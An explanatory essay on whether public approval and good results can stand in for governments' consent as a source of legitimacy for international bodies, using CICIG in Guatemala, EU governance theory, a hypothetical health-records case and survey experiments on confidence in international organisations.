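# Output legitimacy and direct popular support as a substitute for member-state consent

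## What do input legitimacy, output legitimacy and member-state consent mean?

International bodies are organisations that states set up by agreement, with their own staff and tasks. Examples are the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission, which proposes and enforces law for the European Union (EU). Such bodies normally take their authority from member-state consent, which means that governments sign the founding treaties, pay contributions, carry out decisions and can leave. The public may also approve of a body because of what it does for them, whatever their governments think of it. When a body is in dispute with a government, it becomes a practical question whether public approval could replace member-state consent. The same question would arise for an "AI body", a possible future organisation that would develop or control advanced AI on behalf of several states and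 might win public support with new medicines.

Guatemala is an example of the problem. After heavy lobbying by civil society groups and foreign partners, its government asked the United Nations (UN) to set up the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG, its Spanish initials), which began work in 2007 and helped local prosecutors pursue organised crime and corruption. According to International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala’s Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018), the murder rate then fell by an average of 5 per cent a year, while rates in comparable neighbouring countries rose by 1 per cent a year. Crisis Group's statisticians estimated that CICIG's work prevented more than 4,500 killings between 2007 and 2017. CICIG (2019) publicised on its own website a ProDatos poll for the newspaper Prensa Libre that put public support for its work at 72 per cent, and the Inter-American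 Dialogue's *Will Guatemala’s Stalemate Over CICIG Continue* gave a figure of 70 per cent.

President Jimmy Morales did not approve of CICIG. Together with Guatemalan prosecutors, it had tried to lift his immunity to investigate possible illegal campaign finance, and had brought a case against his son and brother, whom a court later cleared. In August 2018 Morales announced that CICIG's mandate would end the following year. WOLA's *President Morales’ Actions Demand a Firm Response from the U.S.* reports that days later the government declared the commission's head, the Colombian judge Iván Velásquez, a threat to public security and told immigration officers to keep him out. The Constitutional Court ruled against the ban, but the government still kept him out. VOA's *Guatemala Bids Goodbye to UN Anti-graft Body as It Wraps Up* reported that CICIG closed on 3 September 2019, the day its mandate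 ended.

### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Supporters of CICIG could call it legitimate because most Guatemalans backed it, while Morales could call it illegitimate because it violated national sovereignty, but they would be using the word in different senses. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) say that an institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, by which they mean the right to issue rules and to attach costs or benefits to get people to follow them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) makes the same distinction between a normative and a descriptive concept.

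"Popular legitimacy" is the usual name for citizens' belief that a body exercises its authority appropriately. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people how much confidence or trust they have in the body. Such polls cannot establish whether the body has a right to that authority. The 72 per cent might have been mistaken about CICIG, just as a majority might be mistaken in hating a body that acts entirely within its rights.

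Finding a body useful is also different from accepting its authority. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people who accept an institution's authority have a "content-independent" reason to follow its rules, which holds whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule they find silly, while someone who comes only when there is a good dinner does not. This matters for a body that hopes to base its authority on its results, because people who are grateful for its benefits may not accept orders they dislike.

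### By the people, for the people, with the people

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the terms "input" and "output" legitimacy into this debate in 1970 and restated the distinction in 1999 with the EU in mind. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he takes the two ideas from the phrases "by the people" and "for the people" in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address.

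Input legitimacy comes from government by the people. Decisions should come from the preferences of the people they bind, who then have a reason to obey because the rules are in some sense their own. Voters who elect the parliament that sets their taxes have this reason. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, which means that decisions should serve the common interest. People then have a reason to obey because government can deal with problems that they cannot solve individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation. An independent central bank that keeps prices stable can claim output legitimacy even though nobody voted for its governors.

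For Scharpf, output legitimacy includes safeguards as well as performance, though people often use the term to mean performance alone. The safeguards, such as individual rights, independent courts and officials whom voters can hold to account, stop rulers from serving themselves or their friends. A body that produced excellent results without them would have only part of what Scharpf means by the term. He also did not think that, in a democratic state, strong output legitimacy could fully make up for weak input legitimacy, or the reverse.

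How much legitimacy a body needs depends on what it asks of people. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, treats legitimacy as whatever leads people to comply with a policy that goes against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. On this account, a policy that makes everyone better off and threatens no one needs little justification, while one that affects life, liberty or property needs a great deal. A body that only handed out medicine would therefore need very little legitimacy, but it would need far more if it told a government to close a laboratory.

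The terms "input" and "output" come from the systems theory of the American political scientist David Easton, who in 1965 described politics as a system that takes in citizens' demands and support and produces decisions. Easton said little about what happens in between. Vivien Schmidt, a scholar of European politics, addresses that stage in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) by adding a third term, "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation with organised interests. Schmidt calls this governing "with the people". A medicines agency has throughput legitimacy if it publishes its evidence, hears patients' groups before it decides and answers for its mistakes.

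An organisation can have one of the three without the others. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) is a recent example of how researchers apply these concepts. It examines the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a technical standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, and AAIF, the foundation that oversees it. The protocol's openness to contributions from the wider community may raise input legitimacy, while the foundation's cap on top-tier members and its restricted governing board may lower it. The paper does not judge whether the results are good.

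According to Freie Universität Berlin's website, Jens Steffek argued at a workshop that the idea of throughput legitimacy could legitimise technocratic institutions and stifle political demands. The worry is reasonable, because consultation lets organised groups take part but does not give the wider public a vote on the outcome.

High public approval is not input legitimacy, because a citizen who tells a pollster that they trust the WHO gains no say over what it does. Most international bodies get their input legitimacy indirectly, through governments that voters choose and that take part in the body's decisions. Schmidt finds that in the EU, input legitimacy comes largely from national politics, while output and throughput legitimacy come mainly from the European level. Buchanan and Keohane point out that each extra step of delegation weakens the effect of the popular will until it is merely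 nominal. Even so, if such a body cut governments out of its decisions, voters would lose their only current way to influence it unless the body created another.

### Support for results and support for the institution

Easton also drew the standard distinction between two kinds of public support. Specific support depends on satisfaction with what an institution is doing now. For example, a parent may approve of a health agency because it has just delivered a vaccine. Diffuse support is an attachment that survives results people dislike. The same parent may still think the agency should be in charge after a vaccination campaign goes badly. Easton compared diffuse support to a reservoir of goodwill that an institution can draw on in bad years.

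Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, used the Watergate scandal to distinguish the two kinds of support. Americans might have lost trust in one president or been moving towards distrust of all presidents. Easton thought the difference was small in wording but could be traumatic for a political system.

Diffuse and specific support are hard to tell apart in surveys. Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus measured diffuse support for the US Supreme Court by asking whether people thought it did its job impartially and competently. Easton suggested that this might be a variety of specific support, which would explain why the answers tracked people's views on policy issues so closely. The same doubt applies to any poll that reports "trust" in an international body. If 72 per cent of a country trusts a commission that is bringing corrupt politicians to trial, that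 figure doesn't show how many would still support it after a botched case.

Diffuse support is closer than specific support to what Buchanan and Keohane mean by accepting authority, because people can support a body in this way, and accept its authority, without liking each of its decisions. It is also the kind of support a body would most need in a dispute with a government. Good results produce specific support first, if they produce any, and whether that becomes diffuse support is an empirical question.

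### What governments consent to

Member-state consent covers governments' agreement to found a body, accept its decisions, pay for it, let it work on their territory and remain members. Public support might be able to replace some of these kinds of consent but not others.

Founding is the hardest step for citizens to take themselves. Scharpf explains that all EU member governments must agree by treaty to move a power to the European level, and all national parliaments must ratify the treaty, with referendums in some countries. In a referendum, citizens vote directly, but on a text that governments have negotiated. Public pressure can start the process, as it did in Guatemala, where campaigners wanted an international commission before the government asked for one, but the request still had to come from the government. Citizens could found a charity with the same aims, but it would have no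 treaty and no powers over a state.

With decisions, much depends on what governments agreed to at the outset. Scharpf distinguishes three ways in which the EU decides:

- By intergovernmental agreement, every government must say yes.
- By joint decision, the Commission shares the choice with the Council, where national ministers sit, and with the elected European Parliament.
- In the supranational mode, an institution such as the European Central Bank or the European Court of Justice decides without further participation by governments.

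In the supranational mode, governments give their consent once, in advance, and may find it very hard to take back. To overturn the Court's reading of a treaty, they must amend the treaty unanimously and have every parliament ratify the change. Scharpf notes that the Court's interpretations went far beyond what the treaty-makers had intended. An earlier agreement can therefore allow a body to act against governments' present wishes for quite some time, even without public support. Public support could matter in a different way where a decision is really advice to individuals, because people can wash their hands or get vaccinated without a minister's permission, although they cannot amend the law on a minister's behalf.

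Money is the easiest form of consent to replace in kind, since anyone can donate it, but the amounts needed can be large. After the United States left the WHO and other countries cut their contributions, the organisation reduced its base budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to 林 (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. Private donors would have had to give $1.1 billion over two years to prevent that cut. CICIG drew on foreign donors, which made it less dependent on the government it was investigating but exposed it to politics in the donor countries. International Crisis Group reports that in May 2018 some Republican members of the US Congress sought to hold back $6 million.

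Cooperation on a state's territory covers visas, police protection, access to files and the enforcement of court orders. Citizens can supply a little of this, for instance by giving evidence or volunteering, but they cannot admit a foreign judge at the airport. In Velásquez's case, the country's highest constitutional court could not get him admitted either, because border officers answered to the government.

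The last form of consent is continued membership. Buchanan and Keohane write of "ongoing consent", and suggest that states might have to reaffirm a founding treaty periodically. CICIG had a similar arrangement. Its mandate came up for renewal every two years, and Guatemala renewed it four times before Morales refused. An expiring mandate ends if the government does nothing, whereas a state must act to leave a permanent organisation, as the United States did with the order that took it out of the WHO in January 2026. More public support is therefore needed to keep an expiring mandate, because the public has to get the government to act by a fixed date. In both cases, individuals cannot remain members once their state has left, though they can vote for a party that promises to rejoin.

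### Three meanings of "substitute"

The word "substitute" covers three separate claims, and evidence for one of them may be no help to the others.

The moral claim is that public support, or the benefits behind it, justifies a body's authority even where governments have refused consent. Someone who accepts this claim could say that CICIG had every right to continue after September 2019, and its closure would not refute them. Widespread belief that a body has a right to rule does not establish that right, so the claim needs an ethical argument as well as polling evidence.

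The political claim is that public support forces governments to defer. They still formally consent, because refusing would lose them votes or bring crowds into the street. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar mechanism working in the opposite direction, in which protesters against the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade between states, did political damage to governments that supported its policies. People may not mobilise as readily to defend a body as to attack one. In Guatemala, the political claim seems to have held for a while and then failed. International Crisis Group thinks that the four renewals of CICIG's mandate reflected its successes and broad public support. CICIG still had that support when its investigators got close to the president's family, but it was not enough to keep the government's consent.

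The material claim is that citizens supply what governments withhold, by giving money or complying voluntarily, without any government having to change its mind. This works only where private people can provide what is needed, so it suits a vaccination campaign much better than an arms inspection or a criminal investigation.

### The chain behind the political claim

The political claim is the most ambitious of the three as a forecast, because a good many things have to go right in turn. A body's good results could make a reluctant government yield only if all of the following held:

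1. **Benefit.** People are actually better off because of what the body does.
2. **Credit.** They know this, and they put it down to the body and not to their own government, a private company or luck.
3. **Support.** Their gratitude becomes support for the body and its authority, beyond a liking for the benefit.
4. **Durability.** The support lasts through failures, hostile campaigns and the passing of time, which is to say that some of it becomes diffuse.
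5. **Deference.** Governments that would prefer to refuse the body give way to that support.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. For example, if each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three, though the real odds surely differ from link to link. The other two claims need fewer links. A material substitute can do without the fifth, and the moral claim may need only the first, if results alone can justify authority.

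CICIG got a long way along this chain. The fall in murders was a real benefit, if Crisis Group's estimate is right. It is less clear that Guatemalans credited CICIG with that fall. Crisis Group attributes the commission's popularity to its prosecution of "previously untouchable elites", and nobody had quantified its contribution to the lower murder rate until Crisis Group did so in 2018. Guatemalans may have supported CICIG more for justice than for safety. Their support was broad, and it outlasted at least several months of open attack by the president. The chain broke at the fifth link, because the prosecutions that had made the commission popular also gave the president a strong personal reason to get rid of it.

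## Can good results justify authority that governments have not granted?

Guatemala's government was able to end CICIG's work, but that does not settle whether the commission had a right to continue. The theorists who have gone furthest in arguing that results can justify authority also require something else, but they disagree about what that is and about how much a government's refusal should count.

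A hypothetical case helps show where their views differ. Suppose twenty states have set up a medical research body whose scientists believe they can cure an inherited disease that kills 50,000 people a year across the member countries. To develop the treatment, they need the complete health records of one member, a country of eight million people that has kept unusually detailed records for decades. The country's elected parliament debates the request and refuses it, because the records contain psychiatric and genetic details and nobody can guarantee anonymity. The founding treaty doesn't mention health records. But one of the body's contractors runs the servers where the country's hospitals store them, so the body could copy them anyway. Would it have the right to do so?

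### What a government's consent is worth

The simplest answer is no, because an international body has only the powers its members gave it. Buchanan and Keohane call the theory behind this answer the "International Legal Pedigree View". It holds that an international institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it by consent under the recognised procedures of international law.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that state consent makes an international body legitimate. Many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights. A government with no right to rule at home has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. Given this, they find it hard to see why state consent should even be necessary.

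If a dictator had refused to release the health records, the refusal would carry no authority of its own, because nobody had chosen the dictator to speak for the patients. The dictator's permission would carry none either, so a body that accepted eight million people's records on that basis could not claim that those people had agreed. The patients would have the same interest in privacy under any government.

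One practical argument for still requiring every government's consent is that it stops strong states from using international bodies to exploit weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this protection does not justify giving tyrannies a veto over any institution, however valuable. They add that weak states hold a majority in multilateral institutions and generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside them. This second point is more convincing for a body in which each state has one vote than for one that a few rich states control. They themselves observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

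The consent of democratic states counts for much more, but it is still not sufficient. A weak democracy can hardly stay out of the WTO, because exclusion would do it so much harm, and an agreement that a country cannot realistically refuse is barely voluntary. Democratic consent is also not always necessary. Sanctions against a state that persecutes a minority can be legitimate even if the majority voted for the persecution. An institution that restrains unjust wars would hardly lose legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected. Buchanan and Keohane therefore settle on a strong presumption that an international institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. A few such states may stay outside without harming its legitimacy, as Switzerland stayed outside the UN until 2002.

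The country with the health records is a democracy of this kind. The presumption is about institutions as a whole, and this one still has twenty members. But the presumption rests on a people's right to govern itself, and the body would override that right by copying the records. In the examples where the right does not prevail, the democracy is doing somebody a grave wrong. Withholding records is not persecution or war, but it does leave foreigners to die, and the parliament had no electoral reason to consider them. Buchanan and Keohane regard this neglect of outsiders as a defect of democracies that international institutions should help to correct.

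They also warn against "duty dumping", their term for assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The same caution seems right for a country that happens to have the only useful records. Someone would still have to show that its citizens owe those records to sick people abroad, and that providing them is a fair share of the burden.

### Serving the public as a democratic standard

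Jens Steffek gives the most ambitious defence of output legitimacy. He argues that it has a democratic side of its own, contrary to the common view that it just means effectiveness, because the test is how far a system of governance produces results that serve the public interest. For an international body, the relevant public is global.

Steffek thinks that whether a body passes this test depends on its ability to keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and base its decisions on sound knowledge. A commission that sets catch limits for fish, for example, would have to resist the largest fleets, respect the rights of coastal communities and know roughly how many fish there are. If it enforced its limits efficiently but for the benefit of one fleet, it would be effective but fail the test. Steffek accepts that international bodies may need some protection from political pressure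 to meet these conditions. The argument is attractive because the groups that press hardest on a body are often the best organised, and they may want something very different from what most people need.

Each of Steffek's conditions raises a question about the health records:

- **Factions.** Did the parliament refuse because its voters care about privacy, or because insurers that sell the same data lobbied it? Does a drug company with a stake in the cure have influence over the body?
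- **Rights.** Can the body protect the privacy of the people in the records as well as the lives of the people with the disease?
- **Knowledge.** Have independent scientists confirmed that no other records would do?

If the answers favoured the body, Steffek's standard would give it a much better case than the Pedigree View does. But Steffek does not approve of insulation from politics in all circumstances. He worries about technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on the interests they assume citizens have and never confront the interests citizens express. Here the citizens have expressed an interest in privacy through their parliament, and officials who copied the records would be putting an assumed interest in the cure above that stated interest.

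Steffek wants arrangements that allow a wide debate about the global public interest when one is needed, while keeping powerful factions at bay. The patients abroad could then have put their case to the people whose records might save them. Probably no one could set up such a debate today. Buchanan and Keohane argued in 2006 that there was no global public, meaning a worldwide political community that habitually discusses common concerns, and no foreseeable prospect of global democracy.

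They propose a standard that does not require one. It adds three criteria to the presumption about democratic consent. "Minimal moral acceptability" means an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. "Comparative benefit" means it must provide something people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. "Institutional integrity" means its conduct must roughly match its stated procedures and goals.

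The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme shows how an institution can deliver goods and still damage its legitimacy. The programme let Iraq, which was under UN sanctions in the 1990s, sell oil under supervision to pay for food. According to Buchanan and Keohane, 3,614 companies sold Iraq $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods under the programme. But more than half of the companies involved in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the UN's overseers did not follow their own accountability procedures.

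Results therefore matter a good deal under this standard, because an institution that cannot do its job undermines its claim to rule. But doing the job well is only one requirement among several. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions, however. An institution that lacked integrity might still be legitimate if it gave important protection to basic rights and the alternatives were even worse.

Outsiders can rarely check the three criteria themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane also expect an institution to release the information outsiders need, justify its important policies in public, and let critics challenge even the terms on which it is accountable. They compare a secretive institution to a seller who won't let a mechanic examine a used car, because people may reasonably assume the worst of either. The medical body could meet these demands by publishing its evidence and answering privacy groups,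 but quietly copying the records through a contractor would violate them even if the cure worked.

### Why output arguments worked in Europe for so long

The EU has given theorists the most material for judging output arguments, because its institutions have long relied on such arguments. Scharpf accepts them only if they point to structures and procedures that generally keep policy in the common interest, so the success of one policy is not enough. The medical body could not justify itself to the people whose records it took just by pointing to the cure. It would have to show that its design reliably protected their interests too.

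For decades European policies seldom needed much justification, because governments filtered out the most contentious ones. When national ministers negotiate over the Commission's proposals, they look for a solution that everyone can accept. Scharpf describes an informal rule that governments concede points of minor importance at home, and the others let them hold out on anything likely to provoke serious domestic opposition. As a result, the EU rarely adopted laws that violated the interests voters cared about most, but it also could not act when those interests directly conflicted.

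Under this rule, the other nineteen members would have accepted the refusal and looked for a compromise. Scharpf recommends another way around deadlock, in which willing states adopt a common solution that binds only them. That would not help here, because the unwilling state has the records.

Governments also protected the EU from its citizens' anger. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, describes the EU as a "government of governments". It has no army, police force or jails to use against its members, so it relies on them to enforce its rules, and they take the blame. During the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, national governments had to destroy healthy cattle and call out the police against protesters, although Scharpf blames the EU for handling the matter badly. Two national ministers resigned. Germany had committed to destroying 400,000 cows but killed only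 80,000 after violent protests and some recovery in the beef market.

Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, explains how the EU gains legitimacy through national governments, which answer to their own voters for the EU laws they carry out. Citizens often do not know which rules come from Brussels, but they know whom they can vote out. Scharpf considers this the best that Europe could rely on for the time being, though not equal to democratic self-government.

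This history is a problem for the argument that good results can replace consent. Elected governments were agreeing to most of the EU's policies and answering for them at home when the EU's good results seemed to justify its authority.

### What failed in the euro crisis

Governments cannot pass on legitimacy in this way to institutions whose decisions they have no part in, such as the European Central Bank. Scharpf thinks the bank's defenders are misleading when they compare it, as they often do, to the independent central banks of democracies. National politicians can change the terms of a national bank's independence, whereas changing the European bank's mandate required a treaty amendment ratified in all 27 member states. The bank's authority therefore rested on the belief that its policy would serve the common good.

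In Scharpf's account, the European Central Bank did what its mandate required, but its single interest rate pushed Germany into a long recession and fed borrowing booms in Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy. When credit dried up after the financial crash of 2008, those five countries suffered most and their public debts rose steeply. European policymakers mostly blamed their governments instead. Whether the interest rate or the governments were at fault, the single currency had not delivered what its supporters had promised.

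The rescue of the euro then damaged the link between governments and voters. From 2010, governments that could no longer borrow affordably received loans on condition that they cut budgets, laid off public employees and raised consumption taxes. In May 2011, every party with a chance of governing Portugal had to promise to carry out the loan conditions whatever the result of the coming election. Portuguese voters could change their government but not the policy, and the leaders most visibly behind it, such as the German chancellor and the French president, were not accountable to them. Parliaments in the lending countries also had little choice but to approve the packages. Scharpf concludes that national governments could no longer pass their own legitimacy on to the EU, because their voters had lost control of the decisions.

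The borrowing governments formally consented by signing the loan agreements. But refusing would have been so harmful that their consent cannot have much moral significance, as with a weak democracy's consent to the WTO.

Scharpf also argues that governments acting together can legitimately bind all of themselves to a general rule but cannot legitimately impose a special sacrifice on one member, because German or Finnish voters have no power to authorise sacrifices by the citizens of Greece or Portugal. On this view, even a unanimous vote by the other nineteen members would give them no authority over the twentieth's health records. They would have that authority if all twenty parliaments had ratified a rule requiring every member to open its records on the same terms.

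Scharpf wrote in July 2012, while the crisis was still unresolved. The euro has survived, so his judgement of its results may have been too gloomy. His argument about special sacrifices does not depend on how the euro performed, and it is the more serious obstacle for a body that wants to justify its authority by its results.

### Moravcsik's more favourable view

The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik sees less wrong with the EU. Before the crisis, he and the Italian scholar Giandomenico Majone argued, in Scharpf's fair summary, that the EU has more elaborate checks on power than most of its members, and that even the most democratic states leave many of the same tasks to unelected officials. They also argued that the EU's openly political decisions still need the agreement of elected governments and the European Parliament, and that it gives a wider range of organised interests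 a hearing than most governments do. Scharpf found many of the arguments on both sides plausible and thought they often concerned different things.

Moravcsik's more theoretical criticism, made with Sangiovanni in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the European Union*, also predates the crisis. It responds to Scharpf's 1999 book, not his later account of the crisis. The book argued that the EU was good at opening markets and bad at protecting people from their effects. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni point out that this counts against the EU's output only if the public interest requires more protection. If more open markets serve the public better, the EU has no harmful bias.

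They also deny that taking a decision away from parliament is a loss in itself. Democracies give some decisions to courts, central banks and regulators because they expect better results, and the consequences can justify doing so. This partly supports the medical body. If the country's parliament had given an independent data authority the power to rule on research requests, and the authority had approved this one, its approval could be legitimate even if most voters disliked it.

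However, nobody had given the medical body that power. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni describe an EU that has little power to tax, spend or coerce and needs repeated consent from national governments. Their defence of delegation therefore gives much less support to a body that overrides a parliament than to one that uses powers a parliament has granted.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

People can agree that curing a fatal disease and protecting privacy both matter, yet disagree about which should give way. The parliament that refused to release the records was weighing one against the other. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni make a similar criticism of Scharpf's idea of the public interest, which includes preventing mass unemployment and extreme poverty and sharing burdens fairly. Few people would object to these aims in general, but they would disagree about what a fair share is.

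Appeals to the public interest often avoid this difficulty. According to the abstract of *Public Interests and the Legitimation of Global Governance Actors*, ideas of the public interest are a major reference point for the legitimation of global governance, yet scholars rarely analyse them closely. A body that defines the public interest itself and then claims to have served it is judging itself by its own standard.

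Defenders of output legitimacy can reply that some interests are too basic for reasonable people to dispute. Buchanan and Keohane, for example, start from rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence. This approach works well when almost everyone gains and nobody loses much, as with the eradication of smallpox, but most policies don't meet these conditions. Scharpf notes that opening state monopolies to competition may have helped consumers, especially in telecommunications, but also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs.

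In the health records case, everyone who would lose their privacy lives in one small state, while most of the people the cure would save live abroad. A large majority across all twenty members might favour releasing the records, but a majority within that state might oppose it. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni identify the geographical scope of majorities as a basic problem for any output argument. The size of the benefit cannot solve this problem, and neither can a vote, because someone must first decide who gets to vote.

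### How could people dismiss a body that stopped serving them?

If a body's authority comes from its results, it should lose that authority when the results turn bad. Somebody must be able to decide that this has happened and make the body stop. Voters can remove a government at an election. Scharpf notes that parliaments can also pass an ordinary law to reverse an independent national agency's decisions or end its independence. The people an international body serves have no comparable power over it.

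Buchanan and Keohane suggest that campaign groups, researchers and other outsiders monitor an institution, and that national legislatures penalise it. The monitoring could influence officials even before it uncovered anything, because they would not know which scattered facts someone might later piece together into a scandal.

This answer is good for a body that still depends on governments but poor for one that has replaced their consent with public support. The outsiders could still expose that body's wrongdoing, but the legislatures would have much less to threaten it with. The more completely a body escaped government control, the more its public would have to rely on its goodwill.

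Holding an organisation accountable afterwards also cannot undo some harms. If the medical body leaked the health records, the country could leave the organisation and its citizens could protest, but neither would make the records private again. When harm would be irreversible, people need a way to refuse beforehand, and in this case the parliamentary vote gave them one.

### Does gratitude amount to permission?

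Suppose the body copies the records, the cure works, and a year later 80 per cent of the country's citizens tell a pollster that they are glad, and perhaps also that they trust the body. Their answers would not be enough to establish that they had approved its action or that their parliament had misjudged them.

But people can be glad of something without having allowed it. A householder may be delighted to find that a stranger has mended the roof, but the stranger had no right to come in and gains no right to return. The 80 per cent also cannot consent for the other 20 per cent, whose records the body took as well. The people it cured abroad have the most reason to be grateful, but they cannot waive the privacy of those whose records were taken.

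People do not seem to judge international bodies by results alone. Steffek (2023), in *Triangulating the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, finds evidence that citizens expect both fair procedures and balanced outcomes in international politics. This evidence about beliefs does not prove that fair procedures are morally required, but it makes it harder to interpret gratitude for a result as approval of how a body achieved it.

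The best reply is that legitimate authority does not always need individual permission, since few people ever agreed to be governed by the state they were born in. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if an institution meets their whole standard, people have moral reasons beyond its usefulness to support it, or at least not to interfere with it. But their standard includes the presumption about democratic consent and requires much more than a record of success, so people's gratitude for an institution's results is not enough to give it authority.

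An emergency would strengthen the body's case. If the disease were an epidemic about to kill millions, many would think it right to copy the records whatever the parliament had decided. But the emergency would justify the act without giving the body any lasting authority. Someone who breaks into a boathouse to save a drowning swimmer does the right thing but gains no right to run the boathouse. Likewise, the body might be justified in copying the records once, but still owe the country an apology and compensation, and have no right to demand anything from it the following year.

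The body could also ask the patients themselves. Many might agree, and their agreement would be real permission, given in advance by the people whose privacy was at stake. But it would cover only their own records, and genetic records reveal things about relatives who may not have agreed. The scientists also need the complete set, so even seven million volunteers would leave them a million records short. Someone would have to decide for the people who said no, and the only institution those people had elected to make such decisions had already refused.

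## Do benefits win public support for the body that provides them?

Gratitude could make an international body harder for a government to get rid of, even if it gives the body no right to rule. This requires people to think better of the body after it has helped them, and they do not always. Most people, for example, use clean water and weather forecasts every day without having any opinion of the organisations that supply them.

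Researchers have studied the question by telling people about a body's good qualities and asking how much confidence they have in it, and by comparing places that received a benefit with similar places that did not.

### What people say when they hear about results

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested how good news about an international body affects people's confidence in it. In autumn 2016, the polling company YouGov questioned 5,721 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most read a one-line statement about a body, for example that the UN responds on time to military conflicts, and then rated their confidence in that body from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a statement. Assignment to the groups was random, so a clear difference between their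 average ratings should come from the statements.

The experiment had three rounds. One was about the UN and military conflicts, one about the UN and climate change, and one about the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The researchers wrote the statements for the experiment and did not base them on the bodies' actual records. Three statements described procedures and three described performance, meaning the effects of what the body does. Averaged over all three rounds, each of the six raised confidence:

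| Statement about the body | What it describes | Average rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | Performance | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | Procedure | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Performance | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | Performance | 0.37 |
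| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

Telling people that the body is effective, the statement closest to what most people mean by output legitimacy, raised average confidence by 0.37 points. Telling them that it meets in public had about the same effect. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.2 points, which is too large to rank the statements in the middle of the table. The experiment does show that a body can win confidence in more than one way, and that good results have no special advantage over good procedures.

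Dellmuth and colleagues consider these effects substantial. The largest is about as big as the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. They also expect that people who kept hearing the same message would respond more strongly than people who read it once. That is possible, but the participants gave their ratings just after reading praise that nobody disputed, and outside an experiment people would also hear criticism. The statements also named no source, and people may react differently when they know who is making the claim.

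The averages also obscure large differences between the bodies. Five of the six statements clearly raised confidence in the IMF. In the round on military conflicts, only the two statements about democracy and open meetings clearly raised confidence in the body concerned, and in the round on climate change none did. The statement about effectiveness had a clear effect only for the IMF. It may have had a modest effect in the other rounds that went undetected because the samples were smaller.

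Dellmuth and colleagues offer several explanations. People knew less about the IMF, so new information may have affected their views more. The IMF also has more power over states than the UN's climate body, and people may expect more of powerful institutions. Many people may approve of fighting climate change regardless of what they hear about the UN's methods. If familiarity is the main reason, both good and bad news could affect support for a new body more than for an old one. Bad news could have the larger effect, because people generally react more strongly to negative information.

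In *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) extended the analysis to seven bodies, including the EU and the African Union. Information about procedure and performance again affected people's confidence, but a wider range of statements had an effect for global bodies than for regional ones.

These experiments measure what people say after reading a sentence, such as a claim that the UN is effective. They don't test whether receiving an actual benefit would have the same effect.

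### Why Cornwall's vote proves little

The EU is the best place to test whether benefits win public support, because it has been giving money to poorer regions for decades. About a third of its budget goes to regional aid, known as Cohesion Policy, which helps pay for things like roads, training schemes and business investment.

Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, received a lot of EU development money. *It's not about the money. EU funds, local opportunities, and Euroscepticism* (Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua, 2020) reports that Cornwall and West Wales and the Valleys were the only two regions of the United Kingdom that qualified for the highest rate of aid at the time of the Brexit referendum. Together they had less than 4 per cent of the country's population but were entitled to about 26 per cent of its EU development funds. In June 2016, 56.5 per cent of Cornwall's voters chose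 to leave the EU.

Nobody knows how Cornwall would have voted without the EU's money, so we can't conclude from its vote to leave that the money won the EU no support there. The region got the aid because it was poor, and people in poor regions are often hostile to the EU for other reasons. If the aid had won over five voters in every hundred, the leave vote would have been 61.5 per cent without it, instead of 56.5 per cent. In that case the aid would have worked quite well, even though most voters still chose to leave.

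Simple comparisons between regions that receive a lot of EU aid and regions that receive little can mislead, because the EU deliberately sends aid to places with economic problems. The aid can then appear to cause the discontent that those problems produce.

### How a funding rule creates a natural experiment

An EU funding rule helps test whether aid increases support for the EU. Regions with income per person below 75 per cent of the EU average qualify for much more aid than regions above that line. A region at 74 per cent is about as poor as one at 76 per cent but gets far more money. If people in regions just below the line are noticeably more favourable to the EU than people in regions just above it, the aid is a likely reason.

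Researchers call this method regression discontinuity. In its simplest form, they estimate an equation like this:

support = a + b × (1 if the region is below the line, 0 if it is above) + f(income)

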